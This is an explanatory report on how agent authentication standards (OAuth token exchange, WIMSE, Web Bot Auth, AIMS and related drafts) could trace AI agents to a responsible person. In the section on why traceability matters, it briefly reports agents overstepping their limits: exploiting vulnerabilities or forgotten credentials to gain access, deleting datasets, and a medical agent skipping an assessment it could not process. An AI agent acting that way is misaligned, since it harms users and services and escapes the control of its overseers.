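# Tracing AI agents to a responsible person: delegation limits, revocation and audit trails in agent authentication standards

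## What are agent authentication drafts, and what do they settle?

An AI agent is software, usually driven by a language model, that takes actions for someone with little step-by-step direction. It might read a calendar, buy a ticket, change a record in a company database or hand part of the job to another agent. Each of these actions involves a request to another computer system, which has to accept or refuse it. Agent authentication drafts are engineers' proposals for how that system should decide. They cover what credentials an agent carries, who issues them and what the system checks. Most circulate at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open, largely volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards.

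Most of the drafts extend mechanisms that websites and companies already use for ordinary software. Those mechanisms were mostly built for narrower purposes than identifying the person responsible for an action.

Suppose Ana asks a software travel agent to book her a trip to Lisbon. The travel agent finds the flights and passes the hotel booking to a sub-agent run by another company. The sub-agent calls a hotel's booking service. Ana is the human principal, the person for whom the agents act. The delegation chain is the ordered record of who passed authority to whom, from Ana to the sub-agent. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026) describes splitting a task among specialised sub-agents as a common pattern that increasingly spans separately run organisations. If the hotel ends up with three rooms reserved instead of one, the request it has on record came from a program it may never have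 dealt with before.

### One OAuth exchange, step by step

OAuth is the usual way to let one application use an account held at another. A scheduling app that connects to a calendar without asking for the calendar's password probably uses it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the older practice of sharing the password. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and had access to everything it protected, with no time limit. The owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposed the whole account.

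OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a short digital credential that a service checks before it allows a request. To see how the travel agent gets one, leave the sub-agent out for a moment and suppose that Ana already has an account with the hotel. OAuth calls Ana the resource owner and the travel agent the client. The hotel's login system is the authorization server, which issues tokens, and its booking service is the resource server, which checks them. The exchange then has six steps:

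1. The travel agent asks for permission to make bookings on Ana's account. Normally it does this by sending her browser to the authorization server.
2. Ana logs in there and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the travel agent with a code that represents her approval. Her password never reaches the agent.
3. The travel agent presents the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity, for instance with a secret it received at registration.
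4. The authorization server checks both and issues an access token.
5. The travel agent sends its booking request to the booking service with the token attached.
6. The booking service checks the token and, if it is valid, handles the request.

Ana takes part only in the first two steps. After that, the programs exchange requests without her until the access token expires. They can continue for longer if the authorization server has also issued a refresh token, a credential the client uses to get new access tokens without asking her again.

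Hardt left the format of the token open. Many vendors settled on the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed bundle of named statements called claims, and Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, turned their various layouts into a common one. Decoded, and with the addresses shortened, Ana's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.hotel.example",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
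  "aud": "booking.hotel.example",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "jti": "dbe39bf3a3ba4238",
  "client_id": "travel-agent",
  "scope": "bookings.read bookings.create"
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. The subject, `sub`, is Ana, identified by an account number that the hotel recognizes but a stranger wouldn't. The audience, `aud`, is the service that should accept the token. The two long numbers are times, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. The server issued the token (`iat`) at 9 a.m. GMT on 5 December 2026, and it expires (`exp`) an hour later. `jti` is a serial number for this one token. `client_id` identifies the travel agent, and `scope` lists the kinds of action the token permits.

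The one-hour lifetime is a choice, because Bertocci's profile requires an expiry time but sets no maximum. In the profile's own example token, the issue and expiry times are about 245 days apart. The scope is also less specific than Ana's instruction. It permits the agent to create bookings but does not record that she wanted one room for three nights.

When the token arrives, the booking service checks that the issuer is the one it expects, that the audience includes itself, that the signature matches the issuer's published key and that the token has not expired. It can do this without contacting the authorization server, which is a large part of the format's appeal but complicates cancelling a token early.

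None of these checks establishes who sent the token. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash because anyone who has one can use it, including a thief. The remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key held by the legitimate client, so that whoever sends the token must also prove they hold the key. OAuth has had one mechanism for this for some time, and its working group discussed another in September 2026.

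### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. Either can happen without the other, though people confuse them because a login screen often handles both at once. A hotel may know which company's software is calling but have no reason to think that a customer sent it. It may also receive a valid token with permission to book without knowing which program is presenting it.

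Agent systems have two parties to authenticate, the agent software and the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body for digital identity, separates proving the software's identity from proving who the user is and that the user meant to delegate these particular permissions. In the six steps above, Ana's login in step 2 authenticates the user, and the agent's secret in step 3 authenticates the software.

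OAuth also allows an exchange that doesn't involve a user. Under the "client credentials" grant, a program authenticates as itself and receives a token for resources that it controls or has arranged to use in advance. Bertocci's profile recommends that `sub` then identify the application. A token that follows this recommendation is valid but doesn't identify a person.

### Acting as Ana, or acting for Ana

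*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation, a distinction central to much of the argument about responsibility. If a program impersonates Ana, services cannot tell the two apart: "A is B within the context of the rights authorized by the token". If Ana delegates to the program, it keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting as her representative. Impersonation need not be fraud, since the authorization server may grant it knowingly and may limit it to certain actions or to a few minutes. But if the program books three hotel rooms while impersonating Ana, the hotel's logs record the booking as hers, and nothing in the logs helps her show that she didn't make it.

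The token printed above avoids the problem because it names both Ana and the travel agent. But South observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and that agents which operate a browser or desktop directly bypass token-based controls altogether. If a travel agent clicks through the hotel's website in Ana's logged-in browser, the hotel can't tell it from Ana. According to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%), which are secret strings that several programs use, or on credentials inherited from a human user.

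Now bring back the hotel sub-agent. Ana never saw it, and the authorization server issued nothing to it. There are roughly three things it could present to the booking service:

- It could present Ana's token, which the travel agent has passed along. The hotel then sees Ana and the travel agent, and the sub-agent is invisible.
- It could present a token of its own, obtained through client credentials. The hotel then sees the sub-agent, and Ana is invisible.
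- It could present a new token, which an authorization server has issued in exchange for the old one and which names Ana together with the agents that act for her.

Jones and colleagues provide for the last of these with an "act" claim that identifies the acting party. They let the authorization server decide whether to issue such a token.

### Three families of drafts

The first family of drafts extends OAuth and addresses whether someone entitled to do so has allowed this software to take this action. OAuth is already the default for agents. The Model Context Protocol, which South describes as the leading way to connect language models to outside tools, has adopted OAuth 2.1. South considers OAuth effective inside a single trust domain (the systems that accept identities from one issuer, usually one organisation) while the user is present, but says it may fall short once agents cross organisations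 or carry on after the user has left. Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. Ana's sub-agent already involves more than one step. The OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 on whether its older assumptions still hold, though Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal there does not mean it has been accepted.

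A second IETF group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), works on identifying which workload is calling. A workload is a running piece of software with its own identity, separate from any person's account. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) describes a credential made up of a signed document, which names the workload and contains a public key, and a matching private key, which the workload keeps secret and uses to prove that the document belongs to it. The hotel sub-agent could use one to show that it is the program its operator deployed. The draft treats AI agents as a special case of delegated workloads, which should stay within the authority of whoever sent them. But the group's charter, on the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page, rules out defining personal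 identities. WIMSE tokens may carry a user's identity as context, although where that identity comes from and how far to trust it are mostly outside the group's scope. Otsuka and colleagues rate WIMSE the most mature option for authentication, but note that it supplies no authorization and that proving which process is running doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

The third family, from the Web Bot Auth group, concerns automated visits to websites. Sites currently recognise bots by their network addresses, or by a line of text in which a program names itself and which anyone can fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that the agent's provider sign each request with a private key and publish the matching public key at a web address. A site can then check that a request comes from the holder of the published key. They note that a valid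 signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page includes agents that retrieve content for end users, but excludes programming interfaces, agent-to-agent traffic and authenticating the users themselves. The work therefore applies when Ana's travel agent browses the hotel's public website, but not when the sub-agent calls the booking service through an interface built for software.

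A hotel could therefore deploy all three and learn which published key signed a website visit, which program is running and what permission it holds. The hotel would learn Ana's identity only if an authorization server put it in a token and every later party passed it along. The charters of two of the three groups exclude establishing who she is.

### From individual draft to RFC

How binding a draft is depends on its status. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, but it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, and it has no formal standing at the IETF until a working group adopts it. The start of the file name indicates whether that has happened. "draft-reece-wimse" indicates Reece's own proposal to the WIMSE group, while "draft-ietf-wimse" indicates a document the group has adopted. If no existing group fits, proponents can ask for a BoF ("birds of a feather") session, which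 tests whether people want a new one.

After adoption, changes need the group's rough agreement, not just the authors'. When the group considers the text finished, a designated "shepherd" writes up its history and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) reviews the text. If the IESG approves it, the text becomes a numbered RFC (Request for Comments). Some RFCs are on the standards track, which starts at Proposed Standard. Others are Informational, meaning they describe something without setting a standard.

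The token format above went from individual draft to published standard in about two and a half years, although it mostly tidied up what commercial products were already doing. *OAuth Access Token JWT Profile* (Bertocci, 2019) appeared as an individual draft in March 2019, and the OAuth group had its own version by late April. The group had reached consensus by September 2020, and the text became RFC 9068, a Proposed Standard, in October 2021. Web Bot Auth has started more slowly. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) was out as an individual draft in May 2025, and that group's own version dates from 1 September 2026, although the charter had set April 2026 as the date for sending finished specifications to the IESG.

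What an IETF document settles depends on its wording as well as its status. Certain capitalized words have fixed meanings. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so software that ignores it does not conform. SHOULD allows exceptions for good reason, provided that the implementer has understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks an option. In Bertocci's profile, a service MUST reject a token meant for a different audience, an authorization server SHOULD include the scope if the client asked for one, and it MAY add details of how the user logged in. The profile requires a `sub` claim in every token, but the rule that `sub` correspond to the resource owner, when there is one, is only a SHOULD.

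The March 2026 version of the WIMSE architecture includes the rule that actions an AI system takes on no particular principal's behalf MUST be clearly distinguishable from delegated ones. This rule is valuable for tracing responsibility, but the word "MUST" can mislead, because the rule is in a draft that the group intends to publish as Informational. Salowey and colleagues issued a further revision in July. The IETF can't compel anyone to follow even a finished standard. Companies adopt RFCs because they want their products to work with other companies' products, or because a customer or regulator insists.

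### The candidate requirements

People concerned with safety and the public interest could ask these standards for four things:

- **A verifiable chain to a responsible person:** the hotel's booking service could check an unbroken record that runs from the sub-agent, through the travel agent, to Ana or to an organisation that answers for the booking.
- **Narrow authority that expires:** each agent would hold only the permissions its part of the trip needs, only for as long as it needs them, and could pass on less than it holds but never more.
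- **Prompt revocation:** Ana, or someone else with the right to do so, could withdraw the agents' authority before it expires, and services would stop honouring it within a short and known time.
- **Audit trails:** the parties would keep attributable records of instructions, delegations, changes of authority and actions, in a form that someone could check afterwards.

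## Why require a responsible person behind an agent, and who has asked for it?

Narrow permissions, quick revocation and good logs are long-standing aims of computer security. A chain back to a responsible person is a more unusual thing to require, since plenty of software runs on credentials that name no one, and it needs an argument of its own. "Person" here covers companies and other organisations that a court can hold liable, which lawyers call legal persons, as well as human beings. The argument goes roughly like this:

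1. AI agents take consequential actions on a large scale and with little supervision.
2. When an agent does harm, the injured party or a regulator must be able to find someone who can answer for it and someone who can stop it.
3. The means of finding them must exist before deployment settles, because adding them afterwards will be slow and costly.
4. Therefore the standards now in draft should require those means.

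### Is scale the problem?

*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that the scale and range of agents' actions could "increase exponentially". (NIST has begun to write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) This is a forecast, and the same page notes that companies have automated their work with code for well over a decade. An ordinary script can change a million records in a night, so scale alone doesn't clearly explain why agents need a rule requiring a responsible person when scripts have done without one.

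The better reason is that an agent works out its own steps from a broad instruction, whereas somebody wrote each step of the script and can usually explain it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes agents that may try several routes to a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete entire datasets or codebases as a result. Strict permissions may not contain them either, because an agent can exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. The person who gave the instruction may therefore not know what the agent did, and anyone harmed may be unaware that there was an instruction. An agent can make this worse by repeating a misjudgement many times before anyone checks.

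### Who answers for forty empty rooms?

Suppose the night manager of the Lisbon hotel finds that an agent has reserved all forty rooms for a festival weekend under the names of guests who don't exist. The manager can cancel the bookings and block the caller without knowing who is behind it. To that extent, the claim that someone must be findable is too strong. But blocking protects only this hotel, and only until the agent returns through another booking company. The manager has to find whoever controls the agent to stop it altogether. If the hotel wants to recover any lost income, it also needs to find who is liable, which may be a different party.

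What the manager can find out depends on how the agent got in:

- **A shared key.** The log contains a key that the hotel issued to a booking company. That company runs many programs on the same key and may not be able to tell which one made the reservations. If the hotel cancels the key, it also cuts off the company's honest customers.
- **Ana's logged-in browser.** The log contains Ana's name. Ana replies, truthfully, that she asked for one room. The hotel has found a person, though quite possibly the wrong one to blame.
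- **The sub-agent's own token.** The token leaves Ana out, but through the sub-agent's registration the hotel can find the company that runs it. The company can switch it off, and the hotel can send it a bill.

In the last of these cases, the hotel may not need Ana. A company with an address and assets is often more useful to an injured party than a named individual, so the argument supports a chain to a responsible person or organisation more firmly than a chain to a human being. The human matters most when there is no company in the chain, for instance when someone runs an agent on their own laptop. NIST expects such local agents to persist.

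The other three requirements would also have helped the hotel. If Ana's permission had covered one room for three nights and the booking service had enforced that limit, the forty reservations would have failed whoever was behind them. Prompt revocation would have limited the damage once somebody noticed, provided the manager could cancel one agent's authority without cancelling everyone's. An audit trail could have shown whether Ana typed the wrong number, the travel agent garbled her request or the sub-agent misread it, which might well decide who pays. A chain to a responsible person does little to prevent the bookings. It mainly helps the hotel get a remedy afterwards, and it may make people more careful because they expect to be held responsible.

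### Does it have to happen now?

There is decent evidence that poor practice is taking hold. NIST's August post says people already commonly hand their personal and work credentials to agents, and attributes early insecure deployments partly to pressure on companies to show a return on their AI spending. The figures Otsuka and colleagues cite on shared and inherited credentials fit this account. Once many services accept agents with such credentials, a service that requires more will probably lose business to those that don't.

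But an insecure practice can be replaced even after it is established. Applications were already collecting their users' passwords when OAuth was introduced, and OAuth still became the usual method. It hasn't fully replaced the old practice, however. According to NIST, security professionals have warned against sharing credentials since passwords were first used, and long-lived tokens have caused many serious incidents, yet developers still give both to agents because that is the fastest way to get something working. Publishing a standard evidently doesn't change behaviour by itself. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that for consumers the secure method will also need to be the easy one.

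Setting a standard early also risks fixing a poor method of proving identity. Identity specialists have not yet agreed on how organisations should deploy agents, and the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for login methods, is only in the early phases of work on agent credentials that can be tied to a user. There is a stronger case for acting early on a credential field for the responsible party and a rule that lets a service refuse requests that leave it empty. Both would be hard to add to millions of running systems, and neither commits anyone to a particular identity scheme.

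### What South and colleagues asked for

Researchers were making the request by January 2025. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed that a third party dealing with an agent should be able to verify three things:

- that it is dealing with an AI agent;
- that the agent is acting on behalf of a specific human user;
- that the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific actions.

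The hotel could not have learned the first of these from the token shown earlier, because `client_id` identifies an application but not what kind of software it is.

South and colleagues propose that the user issue a signed delegation credential containing a unique identifier for the agent, its permissions and their limits, and some information about the user. It could also describe what the agent is bad at. A cryptographic link would tie the credential to the user's digital identity, which could be an email account, a work account or a more robust form of digital identity. Allowing any of these makes the scheme easier to adopt but can weaken accountability, because anyone can open an email account under an invented name. A delegation chain that ends at such an account might meet the requirement without identifying a responsible person.

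The hotel should see the agent's limits even if Ana puts them in her instructions. South and colleagues argue that instructions to a model can fail in various ways, and that controls on the agent's side don't show the service what the agent may do. In their example, a text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's basic credentials, so the portal treats the agent as able to do whatever the physician can. The agent skips a specialist's video assessment, which it cannot process, and gives a diagnosis from the written records alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a human review.

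This is a good argument for describing agents accurately, but it has little to do with tracing them, since everyone in the story knows who the physician is. Another of their examples bears more directly on responsibility. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settle a patient's claim, and a malicious agent impersonates the hospital to submit fraudulent claims. The insurer's agent needs proof that the other agent represents the hospital, which encrypting the connection wouldn't provide.

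The paper builds on earlier proposals for identifiers that distinguish one running agent from another, made by its co-author Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and others. An investigator with only an identifier could tell that the same agent made two sets of bookings, but not who sent it. South and colleagues add the link to a human principal, and argue that others can verify a signed delegation more robustly than a simple ID with a description attached.

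They also present traceability as a way to let agents in. Many websites now ban bots by name, and a platform that has to check its users' ages may exclude every agent. A verifiable link to a checked human user would let the platform admit an agent that fetches information for that user and still turn away the rest.

South, Tulshibagwale and colleagues (2025) soon took up the idea in a white paper on agent identity from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. South began preparing the paper in April 2025 with the foundation's community group on AI identity and Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative.

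### A conditional right to send an agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats these requirements, which may look like burdens on the user, as one side of a bargain. Zhang and Xu ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent for things she could do by hand, and they define a delegation right with four qualifications. The right is revocable, so Ana can end the agent's access. It is identity-preserving, so the agent acts as her representative, not as a new owner of the account. It is limited to what Ana herself may do. And it is "mode-specific", meaning it concerns how she exercises a permission she already has and gives her no new ones.

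Ana's claim fails if the automation is unauthorised, exceeds its scope, is unsafe, or cannot be revoked or audited. An agent also has no protection if it bypasses a site's security or exposes other people's data outside its task. An agent's provider cannot claim access without a user's authorisation.

Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements in an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform:

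- **Platform control.** The platform may refuse any agent. Users and agent providers build tools around a particular platform, and once they have spent the money the platform can threaten to shut them out or demand a share of the gains. They foresee this and invest too little.
- **User control.** The user may send any agent. The threat recedes, but the agent provider bears only part of the cost when something goes wrong. The rest falls on the platform, other users and third parties, so the provider spends too little on safety.
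- **Certified delegation.** The platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards for authorisation, security, auditability and so on. It remains free to refuse the others.

This adds a mechanism that the four-step version of the safety argument lacks. Agent providers will take more care if they bear more of the cost of accidents, and nobody can pass the cost to them without knowing which provider was involved. Honest operators also have a reason to identify themselves, since they receive guaranteed access in return. The support is theoretical, though. Zhang and Xu describe their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute, and find that platform control does better where privacy or harm to third parties dominates.

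### NIST's questions, and who replied

NIST made the most prominent official request for views in February 2026, in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It proposed a demonstration project and asked the public basic questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information is essential for identifying an AI agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

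The project is narrower than the argument for traceability. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a demonstration for enterprise settings that does not target agents from untrusted outside sources. The work will be useful to a company that wants to keep track of its own agents, but it largely leaves out cases like the Lisbon hotel, which has to deal with a stranger's agent.

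In the August post, which draws on those responses, NIST asks for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". The words "or system" allow a chain to end at a system, which identifies no one who can answer a complaint unless another record connects the system to its owner. NIST treats consumers' agents as the harder problem, because a business has little or no control over how they identify themselves. Fisher and Galluzzo promised a follow-up on the principles that durable designs need, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared on 27 October.

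Several of those who responded to NIST or wrote publicly on the same questions explicitly asked for a responsible party, but they differ on who it should be. SpruceID, a digital identity company, wants every working agent to have a unique identifier tied to its organisation and to a delegation chain that leads to "a responsible legal person". The agent would have a lasting identity but only temporary, task-specific permissions. Persona (2026), which sells identity verification, wants the chain to start with a human or organisation whose identity is checked to a high standard at the moment of delegation. Otherwise, it argues, an audit trail records what happened but "you won't know who is actually accountable".

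Persona is right that a careful record built on an unverified name is weak evidence, but it would also profit if regulators agreed. Much of the published comment reflects the same commercial interest. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions asked for durable logs, transparent attribution of actions and a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent did. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes the members behind its response as practitioners from large technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors, and independent researchers. These people know the systems well, but few of them represent people harmed by someone else's agent.

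Few published comments appear to come from civil-society groups, though there may be others that are hard to find among the more than 600 responses. One of them, *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that every agent be tied to a real and unique human being. To protect that person's privacy, each service would see only a pseudonym specific to that service. Every step in the delegation chain would be signed, could only narrow the authority it passed on, and would lead back to the pseudonym.

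Requiring a unique human is useful because companies are easy to set up, and one person can hide behind a dozen of them. But the requirement suits some agents badly. If a bank runs an agent every night to reconcile its accounts, the bank is the natural party to hold responsible, and the employee who started the program may have left years ago. SpruceID's "legal person" handles that case better. A workable rule would probably have to accept either a human or an organisation, with some check that any organisation named in the chain exists and accepts responsibility.

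### What a name cannot do

The person an agent is traced to may be a front. Someone who wants to run a harmful agent can pay a stranger to register it, use a stolen account or form a company with no assets. Checking identities at the moment of delegation makes this harder, and allowing only one credential per person would limit how many identities someone could claim. Neither measure reveals who is behind the front, but an investigator would at least have somebody to question, which a shared key does not provide.

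A standard also cannot force a determined wrongdoer to attach an honest credential to an agent. The usual answer is for services to turn away agents that lack one. That works reasonably well on an interface built for software, where the service already demands a credential, but much less well on an ordinary website, where an agent in a logged-in browser can pass for its user. The requirement would therefore constrain mainly careless and law-abiding people. It would still help if careless use causes much of the harm, as it does in the forty-room example, but it is unlikely to stop organised fraud.

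Identifying every responsible person would not change how agents behave. Everyone may know who Ana is, and she may have given valid permission for everything, but her agent can still misread her request. A reader commented under NIST's August post that an agent can switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different path to its goal, so that its work drifts from what the person intended even though every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Asking the person to approve each change is a poor remedy. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which users click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. The record then contains an approval for every step, though the person may not have considered any of them.

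Liability can encourage operators to test and restrict their agents beforehand, but it does less about harms that nobody foresaw or that exceed what the responsible person could pay. Security agencies have given advice that applies whether or not that person can be found. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that they tell organisations to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For the Lisbon hotel, that might mean holding any booking of more than five rooms until staff have phoned the customer.

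## Can a token prove a chain back to a person?

If a sub-agent made the booking, the hotel would naturally look in the sub-agent's token to find out which customer to phone. OAuth has had a way to record a delegation chain in a token since January 2020, when the IETF published the Token Exchange standard by Jones and colleagues as RFC 8693. Most of the drafts for agents build on this standard and share its limits.

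### Ana's token after two exchanges

In a token exchange, a program sends the authorization server a token it already holds and asks for a different one. The request must contain a subject token, which represents the party the request is for. It may also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will act. Without an actor token, the server can only issue a token for impersonation, which makes the agent appear to be Ana. With both tokens, the server can put Ana in the `sub` claim and the agent in the `act` claim.

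Suppose the sub-agent belongs to a company called Rooms, and the hotel's authorization server accepts credentials from both agents. Ana's original token has her account number in `sub` and no `act`. The chain then grows like this:

1. The travel agent sends the server Ana's token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. It gets back a token meant for Rooms' sub-agent, with Ana still in `sub` and the travel agent in `act`.
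2. The travel agent passes this token to the sub-agent along with the job.
3. The sub-agent sends the server the token it has just received, together with its own credential, and asks for a token for the booking service. The server writes the sub-agent into `act` and moves the travel agent one level further in.

The booking service receives this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.hotel.example",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
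  "aud": "booking.hotel.example",
  "exp": 1796461800,
  "scope": "bookings.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent.rooms.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent.travel.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested `act` identifies the oldest. The server has also removed the permission to read bookings, although the RFC doesn't require it to narrow the authority it passes on.

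The authorization server signs the whole token, so the booking service can tell that nobody has altered the names. The signature is fairly good evidence of the chain here, because the hotel runs the server and it handled both exchanges, but its strength depends on how carefully the server checked the two agents. Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether to authenticate the programs that ask for exchanges, and warn that without this check anyone holding a stolen token can trade it for others.

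Nor does the token show that Ana is a human being, since `sub` can also identify a program.

### What the hotel may do with the earlier names

The RFC requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it applies its access policy. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions".

Suppose the hotel banned the travel agent after the night of the forty rooms. The token above lists the travel agent as an earlier actor, so a booking service that follows the RFC must ignore that name and decide based on Ana, the sub-agent and the permissions. The hotel can still enforce its ban one step earlier, when the travel agent asks the hotel's authorization server for the first exchange, but not if another company's server handles that exchange.

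A likely reason for the rule is that the booking service deals directly with the sub-agent but knows about the travel agent only secondhand. Basing access decisions on secondhand information is risky, and a sub-agent might gain access by leaving out a name that would count against it.

The rule still allows a requirement that a top-level claim, such as `sub`, name the responsible party. The hotel may refuse any token whose subject it can't match to a customer, but it may not refuse a token because an actor in the middle of the chain is suspect. A safety rule requiring services to judge every link before acting would therefore conflict with RFC 8693, unless a later standard changed this for agents.

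### Naming the agent when Ana consents

In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), who both work for the identity software company WSO2, deal with the first link, between Ana and the travel agent. In ordinary OAuth, Ana approves an application, but if that application runs many agents, the token doesn't show which of them she approved.

In this design, when the application sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, it adds a `requested_actor` parameter naming the agent. The server must check that it recognises that agent. If Ana consents, the server issues the usual short-lived code and links it to her, the application and the agent. To exchange the code for a token, the application must also supply an `actor_token`, the agent's own credential, and the server must confirm that it belongs to the agent Ana approved. The resulting token must contain an `act` claim with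 the agent's identifier.

This draft comes closest to requiring a human, since the flow starts with a user who logs in and consents. The overview describes the server presenting a consent screen, but the detailed rules make that screen optional (MAY) and only recommend (SHOULD) that it identify the application, the agent and the permissions. A server could apparently conform without showing Ana which agent she was authorising.

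Chiradeep (2026), a contributor to the OAuth mailing list, wrote in March that the design handles a single delegation well but doesn't cover longer chains. Ana's token could use the optional `may_act` claim in RFC 8693 to name in advance who may act for her. Dissanayaka pointed out in the same discussion that an agent often doesn't know which sub-agents it will need until it is working, so a complete list would require perfect foresight and could make tokens enormous. Dissanayaka was considering an extra step in which the primary agent asks the server to approve each sub-agent when needed, with a notification to the user in risky cases. The August 2025 version of the draft expired on 27 February 2026, the day of Dissanayaka's message.

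### Labels for kinds of actor

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026, no employer listed) aims to standardize how the chain is written. It gives three fields fixed meanings: `client_id` identifies the registered application, `sub` identifies the party whose authority the agent is using, and the outermost `act` identifies the party making the current request. Many deployments infer the agent from `client_id`, but McGuinness argues that this fails when one registration covers several agents or when a token passes between companies.

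The draft also adds a `sub_profile` label for the kind of entity the subject is. The `sub` field may hold an end user, a service account, an AI agent or another workload, and a service has no standard way to tell which. With the label, the hotel could accept bookings only when the subject is an end user, or phone someone only when it isn't. This may be the draft's most useful idea for tracing responsibility, and it would take little work to add, but the hotel would still have to trust the issuer to label the subject correctly.

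The draft defines the subject as the original authorising party, which need not be human and could be, for example, "an end-user or an upstream service". McGuinness leaves it to agreements between companies or to local configuration to settle whether a particular agent may act for a particular subject. The draft preserves the names of earlier actors but gives them no standard role in access decisions. It does let a company use them under its own policy, which makes it slightly more permissive than the RFC.

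### A signature at every hop

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers the middle of the chain. The four engineers come from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and the networking company Aryaka. An earlier version of the draft, on file at the IETF, described a "Delegation Auditability Gap" in RFC 8693, in which services can't verify the full path of a request.

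Under the draft's scheme, each piece of work gets an identifier at the start and keeps it throughout. A party joins the chain only when it acts towards someone else, so the hotel doesn't become a link merely by receiving a token. Whoever deploys the scheme makes two choices, one of which is how much of the chain each recipient sees: all of it, a selected part or only the current actor. The draft's examples include an emergency change to critical infrastructure, where the recipient sees everyone in the chain, and a bank's payment pipeline, where each recipient sees only the party immediately before it.

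The other choice is between a "declared" chain, in which the authorization server asserts who took part, and a "verified" chain, in which each actor signs a statement of its own step. In a verified chain, the token also carries a running commitment, a value that links the latest step to the signed steps before it, so if someone later alters a step, the values no longer match. Rooms' sub-agent would then need the travel agent's key to fake the travel agent's participation. A recipient can optionally sign an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a particular request.

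Verified chains are the strongest of these mechanisms, but they work only if someone keeps the signed statements. They also add no information about Ana, because `sub` has the same meaning in the draft as in RFC 8693, so the chain can start from a person, a company's system or anything else with an identifier.

Several other proposals overlap with this one. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) is an optional companion to McGuinness's profile, for services that want independent evidence of earlier hops. Another companion at the IETF has each actor sign its own hop. *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) would put a separate `delegation_chain` claim beside `act`. There is evidently demand for a verifiable chain, but until one design is widely adopted, two companies could both truthfully claim to support delegation chains and be unable to read each other's.

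### AIMS, the draft with a working group behind it

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine existing standards, rather than define a new protocol, so that an agent has an identity, short-lived credentials and limited permissions. The draft is usually called AIMS, after its name for the resulting system, an Agent Identity Management System. Kasselman, Lombardo and their four co-authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. By 9 September 2026 the WIMSE working group had adopted the draft, which continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. None of the other three drafts shows any sign of adoption by a working group, so AIMS is probably the best place to start for anyone who wants to get a requirement into a standard soon.

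The July version, the last before adoption, puts the agent's identity in `client_id`. If the agent is acting for someone, that party goes in `sub`, and services must use both identifiers when they decide on access. This conflicts with McGuinness's rule that `client_id` never identifies the actor. A hotel searching its logs for the responsible agent would therefore have to know which convention the token's issuer had followed.

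Kasselman and colleagues do not require a human principal. They allow agents to act for a user, for a system such as a batch job or another agent, or "on their own behalf". They require every audit event to record the agent's identifier, but the user or system behind it only "when present".

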